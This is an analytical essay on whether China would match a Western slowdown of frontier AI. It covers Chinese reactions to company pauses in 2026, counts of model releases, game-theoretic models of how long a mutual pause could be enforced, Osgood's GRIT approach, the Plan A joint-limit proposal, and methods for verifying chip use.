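Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist whom Qi interviewed, saw the proposal as a trick. "No company will actually slow down," he said in an article published on 16 September. OpenAI had already paused once, in August, and it paused again four days after the article appeared. His mistake shows that the August pause had made little impression, at least on him.

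These speakers could reject the American proposal without denying that AI was dangerous. On the day of Guo's remarks, China's cybersecurity standards body published the framework that warned of recursive self-improvement. Chelsey Tam, an analyst at the research company Morningstar, thinks Beijing has a clear motive to promote safety because it wants AI without social or political instability.

### What engineers and advisers said

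Chinese engineers mostly objected that a pause would be unfair to latecomers. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote on X on 11 September that people who already had resources could withstand a pause, while those still building their careers could not. He thought a pause might shut newer companies out of frontier AI before they could compete. Amodei's essay appeared the next day, so Zhang must have been answering earlier talk of a pause.

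Lin Junyang, who used to lead Qwen's research, complained on 13 September that Americans were telling him to slow down just as he was trying to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why they always had the right to define the game and change its rules. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit.

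Four engineers can't speak for their companies, and journalists tend to quote the angriest posts. Still, the engineers' complaint fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the side that is behind has less reason to pause because a pause by both would keep it behind.

Senior advisers gave more considered replies in early December, at a forum in Hong Kong that two Chinese universities ran with the National University of Singapore. Gao Wen said regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy and should not hold AI back over any single worry. He puts development first but accepts limits on systems that could rewrite their own goals. According to Kanchwala, Gong Ke said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. Gong also wanted companies to be required to report incidents, and compared AI with civil aviation, which has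 kept innovating under strict safety rules.

Gong's comparison allows for more restraint than he may have intended. Aviation authorities must approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. In March 2019 China's regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX two days before the American regulator did. An AI regulator with similar powers could keep a dangerous model out of use for months.

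Xue Lan, who chaired the session, said recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Amodei gives much the same reason for slowing down, but Xue preferred to monitor models' behavior closely. The advisers' reported remarks are about whether to slow AI at all and don't cover what China should do if Washington placed binding limits on American companies.

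### What Chinese companies did

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 new models from ten leading Chinese companies in September, including image and voice models but not adaptations of other companies' models. Nikkei gave no figure for any earlier month, so its count can't show whether the pace had changed, though United Daily News reported it under a headline that said Chinese development was still speeding up.

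The same article cites a second count, by the website BenchLM, which covers only language models from eight Chinese companies. They released two from January to March, 17 from April to June and 20 from July to September. The first-quarter figure looks too low to trust. Releases rose by only 18 per cent between the second and third quarters, and most of the third quarter was over before Amodei published his essay. The third quarter's average of about seven a month isn't comparable with Nikkei's 16, because Nikkei included more companies and more kinds of model. BenchLM counted 59 models from American companies over the same nine months, compared with 39 from the Chinese ones.

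Several of the September models were small, cheap versions that did little to advance the frontier. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, before the essay appeared, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3-FlashX on the 18th. AI agents process a lot of text, so their users want low prices. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that each new generation of Chinese models lowers prices and that customers have little loyalty to any model. A company in that market has to keep releasing models whatever American laboratories do.

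On 22 September Alibaba announced that it would develop Qwen models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times as many as in its August flagship. Alibaba clearly didn't intend to slow down, but it had probably decided on models of that size before Amodei's essay appeared ten days earlier.

Chinese companies also raised a lot of money. Zhipu announced on 13 September that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan ($5 billion) and would spend 60 per cent of it on its next models and on a system that could train itself. By early October Moonshot AI had closed a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. Three large companies from other parts of the technology industry were starting to build their own models, according to The Information's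 *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*.

These investments would help Chinese companies speed up if they could get enough chips. But they don't show that investors saw the American pauses as an opportunity. Zhipu must have been negotiating well before it announced its deal, and investors were just as keen on American AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, nearly seven times the minimum DeepSeek was seeking.

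A Chinese company could have held a model back for safety without telling anyone, and outsiders might have blamed the delay on a shortage of chips. ChinaTalk reports some evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out, while American ones often hold theirs back for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos from February to June. A secret delay for safety therefore looks unlikely, but counting releases can't rule it out.

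In November, Beijing was still keeping some 600,000 Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong. If it had seen the American pauses as a chance to race ahead, it would probably have let mainland laboratories have them.

### What the pauses can and cannot show

China seems to have continued at its own pace. Chinese companies kept releasing models and raising money, and neither they nor the government is known to have changed course because of the pauses. But it was too early to see much of a response. A frontier model takes months to train and test, so companies had started work on most of September's releases long before Amodei's essay. Even a company that decided that week to exploit the pauses might have had nothing to release by December.

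Any effect of slower American progress on Chinese developers would take longer still. ChinaTalk starts from an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about half. Chinese developers also learn from American research and can buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new. American companies kept releasing models all autumn, so Chinese developers had plenty to learn from. If Anthropic's delay makes its next model late, Chinese developers may not feel the effect until well into 2027.

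The pauses also gave Beijing little reason to believe that the United States was holding back. President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and the companies could resume work whenever they liked. In the earlier worked example, with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, China would have to be at least 68 per cent sure of Western restraint before matching it was the better choice. Altman and Brockman admitted that they often made safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, so Beijing could hardly be confident about every laboratory. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which may make its progress easier to follow.

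Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for sending China a much stronger signal. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow. The 2026 pauses did not test this proposal, because they lasted weeks and most work continued.

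No one can separate China's reaction to the slowdown from its reaction to the chip controls that Amodei wanted alongside it. China might have responded more favorably to a slowdown without new controls, but nobody tried one.

The episode is only weak evidence about whether China would match a slowdown led by the American government. Even if China were willing to match one, it would probably have carried on through a few weeks of company pauses. As a rough calculation, suppose the probability of its carrying on was 90 per cent if it was willing to match and 98 per cent if it would never match. Someone who had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that China would match should then lower that only to about 28 per cent.

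The evidence about voluntary pauses by companies is stronger. If a China inclined to match such pauses would have shown some sign of it half the time, the absence of any sign lowers the same starting estimate of 30 per cent to about 18. America also kept its lead after the short pauses, since the research company Artificial Analysis still ranked American models ahead of Chinese ones that autumn. But a few weeks were unlikely to erase a seven-month lead, so this doesn't refute the prediction that China would overtake the West during a long slowdown.

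Beijing also had nobody to make a deal with. OpenAI can stop its own training, but it can't lift export controls or promise that Google will stop too.

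## What kind of Western slowdown would China be most likely to match?

Whether China matched a Western slowdown would probably depend on who slowed down and on what terms. Unlike the companies that slowed down in 2026, the American government could offer Beijing something in return, such as chips, inspections or a pause that binds every American laboratory.

| | Companies slow down, Washington tightens chip controls | Washington pauses frontier AI and invites China to join | Both governments accept a limit and inspect each other |
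|---|---|---|---|
| What Beijing would see | Companies that can resume at any time, and an attempt to hold China back | A rule that covers every American laboratory | Foreign inspectors in both countries' data centres |
| What China gains by matching | Little, except less danger from its own work | Less danger, and perhaps a longer American pause | Less danger, and a check on American progress |
| What China risks by matching | Staying second, with fewer chips | Staying second if the next president ends the pause | Exposing its laboratories and perhaps its military computing |
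| What happens if China carries on | It narrows the gap a little | It has months to catch up | America carries on too |

China could benefit from the first two kinds of slowdown without slowing down itself, but under a negotiated limit, the West slows down only if China does.

### How long could the West pause alone?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer, until only its own, slower research moves it forward, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

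Let a be the speed of the follower's own research, G the gap when the leader stops, and δ the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months, where ln is the natural logarithm. The more the follower relied on the leader before the pause, the longer it takes to catch up.

Gan took the 12 months and the six-month lag as assumptions from the AI Futures Project. For both to hold, Gan calculated, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

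On Gan's figures, the leader could also slow down until it used just 0.86 per cent of its computing power for research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed, and still stay ahead. But the follower would end up so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to react to a surprise.

Tighter chip controls add little time in this model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. So protecting American research secrets might add more than twice as much time as slowing the growth of Chinese computing power. Adding chip controls to a company slowdown could gain America about a month and end any chance that Beijing would match the slowdown, since Chinese state newspapers already treated the two together as containment.

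### A government pause and Osgood's small steps

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the best-known scenarios of a race to superintelligence, thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued that American rules would also slow China because so much Chinese progress depends on American work.

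This makes a government pause safer for America but does not give China a reason to join. If Beijing declined, it could use the pause to catch up. Washington could make matching more attractive by setting an end date and offering to extend the pause only if China joined. In Gan's model, that date would have to fall within the first 12 months.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more gradual approach in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites its rival to reciprocate. It makes the concession on schedule even if the rival has not answered. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side does just enough to restore the balance.

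Osgood said the rival must be able to check each step, and no step may leave the first side unable to defend itself. The first side also has to keep making concessions for a while, because a suspicious rival will assume the first one is a trick.

Leaders have since tried similar steps, with mixed results. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same, and a treaty banning such tests followed within two months. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. But when Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in August 1985, the United States kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987.

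Kennedy and Bush both made their offers when Moscow had its own reasons to want less tension, so their success doesn't prove the method works. China also stayed out of both exchanges, much as it ignored or exploited other limits on weapons it valued.

A Western pause of a few months would probably meet Osgood's condition about defence, but one of several years would not. His condition about checking is harder to meet. China can see an American data centre by satellite but not what its chips are doing, so the United States would have to let inspectors in before China could tell the pause was real.

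### Would a pause cost enough to be convincing?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how America could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Much of its answer also applies to a promise to pause.

There are several kinds of costly signal. A sunk cost is one that a government bears at once, whatever it does later. It is weak evidence of good intentions in this case, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gladly bear it to keep them calm in the meantime. Costs that continue whatever the government does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, have the same weakness. A public promise is different because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. But a country with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation.

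Patell and Guest see more promise in having a government put up something valuable that it gets back by keeping its word. For example, America could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If America broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They admit that this is far outside normal policy, and that a country about to gain enormous power might consider the chips a small loss.

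They also propose more ordinary measures. Congress could take a larger role in decisions to launch a first strike, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. These measures would not slow AI down, but they might make a pause easier for China to match, because it would have less to fear from the leader if it stayed in second place.

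Besides a change of president, Beijing would have to worry about what any president might want once America was much stronger. Patell and Guest think layers of weaker measures could be enough if China were only uncertain about American intentions, but probably not if it were sure that America could and would dominate it.

A long pause has one advantage over ordinary sunk costs as a signal, because every month of it uses up some of the American lead, which a government bent on dominance would most want to keep. A short pause gives up much less of that lead, so Beijing could reasonably dismiss it as a break before America resumes racing. A pause short enough to be safe for America may therefore give up too little to persuade anyone.

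### Plan A, a limit that both sides can check

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown. The announcement calls its Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". Plan A aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, opening laboratories to scrutiny and spreading power among more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

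In the scenario, the United States and China make the agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training models, but under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. In 2035 the two countries pause at the level of top human experts, and they resume in 2040 if they know how to make superintelligence safe. Frontier laboratories must publish how they train their models, but conversations with customers stay private.

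Plan A is also designed so that neither side gains by leaving the deal. Each could build its new data centres where the other can reach them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each government could destroy the other's new centres without attacking its rival's home territory.

According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the project, China might agree to a deal because it shares some American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A critique, also called *AI 2040*, argues that China leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and much else, and that a confident government may not think it needs such an intrusive deal to avoid falling behind. Replying to the critique, a defender of the plan conceded that the case for Chinese interest would be much weaker if China caught up or did not see why a gap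 of a few months could be fatal.

The critique also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. At one point in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators don't, so the president and Xi Jinping threaten each other until Xi gives in. A government would hesitate to give a rival the power to damage its economy if the two had no better way to settle such disputes.

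The two sides would also have to agree on who should be ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. But if America kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. *AI 2040*, the plan Friedman criticises, puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

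A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable and that the two governments should talk only about the most extreme risks. One subject might be systems that could rewrite their own goals, which Gao Wen would restrict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build the laws, institutions and technology for halting dangerous AI work, which it calls an "Off Switch", and decide later whether to use it. Beijing could join that effort without agreeing that AI is already too dangerous.

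### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

If both sides stop, the gap between their models stays the same. But the number of chips in the world keeps growing, so a country that cheats late in the pause can do its research faster than one that cheats at the start. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year.

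| Months into the pause when the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch the halted leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The right-hand column is also the time the leader has to discover the cheating and start work again.

Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough inspection. He gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other side resumes and both get 1.0. A government has no reason to cheat if inspectors have at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time. At 32 per cent, cheating gives an average payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the pause.

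Inspectors have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on, so maintaining a 32 per cent chance of detection requires more intense and expensive inspection. Neither government would pay more than 1.5 for it, the difference in value between a joint pause and a race. At the cost Gan assumes, they reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when inspectors have 6.9 months to detect cheating.

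Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Last month in which both sides would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
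| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. The 31.8-month figure depends partly on the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. The leader would then restart on schedule, before a cheater could catch up.

Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says no evidence guided some of them. Other reasonable values give very different results. In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, a full-speed race is so dangerous that the leader would at first be too frightened to resume it, so its threat to do so would not deter anyone. With that level of danger, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If an unrestrained race by the leader alone carried a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75, the agreement would barely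 last beyond its first days.

The last row of the table complicates the findings of Roussel and colleagues. In their model, evenly matched rivals agree to pause more readily than unequal ones, but in Gan's model, evenly matched rivals have less time to catch each other cheating. A shrinking American lead could therefore make China more willing to sign an agreement but also make that agreement harder to enforce.

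Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than any figure in the table. But Gan assumes the cheater can run its whole research programme in secret, whereas under Plan A most of its chips would sit in audited data centres. If it could hide only 1.5 per cent of them, its own research would run at about an eighth of full speed, since the square root of 0.015 is about 0.12. By the constant-speed formula, it would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12.

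### Would China sign and cheat?

Hawks in Washington could reply that China would sign an agreement and break it, or drag out the talks while its laboratories caught up. They could cite the missiles China built while its rivals had given up theirs, and the American charge that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020.

Supporters of an agreement answer that it doesn't depend on trust, only on detecting cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Gan's model supports this in principle, but inspections just strong enough to deter cheating would catch it in time in only 32 per cent of cases. A government that wanted to cheat more than Gan assumes would therefore succeed about two times in three. To cut its chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to be about six times as likely to detect the cheating in any month. Neither government would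 pay for that unless monitoring cost over 70 per cent less than Gan assumes.

China would benefit from stalling negotiations mainly during a unilateral Western pause, because each month of talks would give it more time to catch up. If neither side slows down until inspections work, American laboratories can continue their work during the talks and China gains nothing by delaying. Beijing has reason to doubt American promises too, since the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018.

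### What inspectors could check

Verification has precedents. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but a count would not show what the chips were computing.

| Method | What it could show | How far along it is |
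|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the largest data centres are | In use, but weak for small or hidden sites |
| Sales and factory records | Who bought new chips | Available for legal sales, unreliable for smuggled chips |
| Visits to chip factories and data centres | How many chips there are | Possible now if both governments agree |
| Chips that report their location | Whether someone has moved them | Unproven, since an owner who extracts a chip's secret key could fake its location |
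| Devices that monitor what chips are doing | Whether a training run breaks the rules | One to two years away, according to *Introducing Plan A* |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Automatic limits on use | Perhaps several years away, according to Patell and Guest |
| Interviews and audits of laboratory records | Secret research on new methods | Possible now, but easy to mislead |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the number of calculations in a training run, which inspectors could check by tracking chips and how people use them. It also proposes a legal ban on some kinds of research. That ban would be harder to police, because a few people can work out a better training method without a large data centre.

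Plan A's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips also looks optimistic for China. By ChinaTalk's count, the untraced 1.5 per cent of Chinese computing power would equal about 42,000 H100s. But ChinaTalk's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million, and Nvidia's records don't show who bought them. Beijing would have to find and declare most of these chips itself, and outsiders would struggle to tell if it had kept some back. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges great uncertainty about covert projects.

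Hiding a frontier training run by spreading it over many ordinary machines looks much harder. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of this kind reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Better methods would reduce that share over time, which is another reason a pause would become harder to police.

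The equipment may be cheap. Plan A's supporters estimate that the first round would cost less than $10 billion, with 0.1 to 1 per cent added to the cost of each new data centre. The greater drawback would be the loss of secrets, which Gan's model leaves out. Inspectors who can confirm that a laboratory is not training a forbidden model may also learn how it trains the permitted ones, and Trump has already refused that kind of openness.

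Before either country slowed down, Washington could start by inviting Chinese inspectors to test monitoring devices at one data centre that does no secret work. That would fit Osgood's conditions, since Beijing could see the step for itself and America would lose almost none of its lead. China could respond by opening one of its own data centres to inspection.
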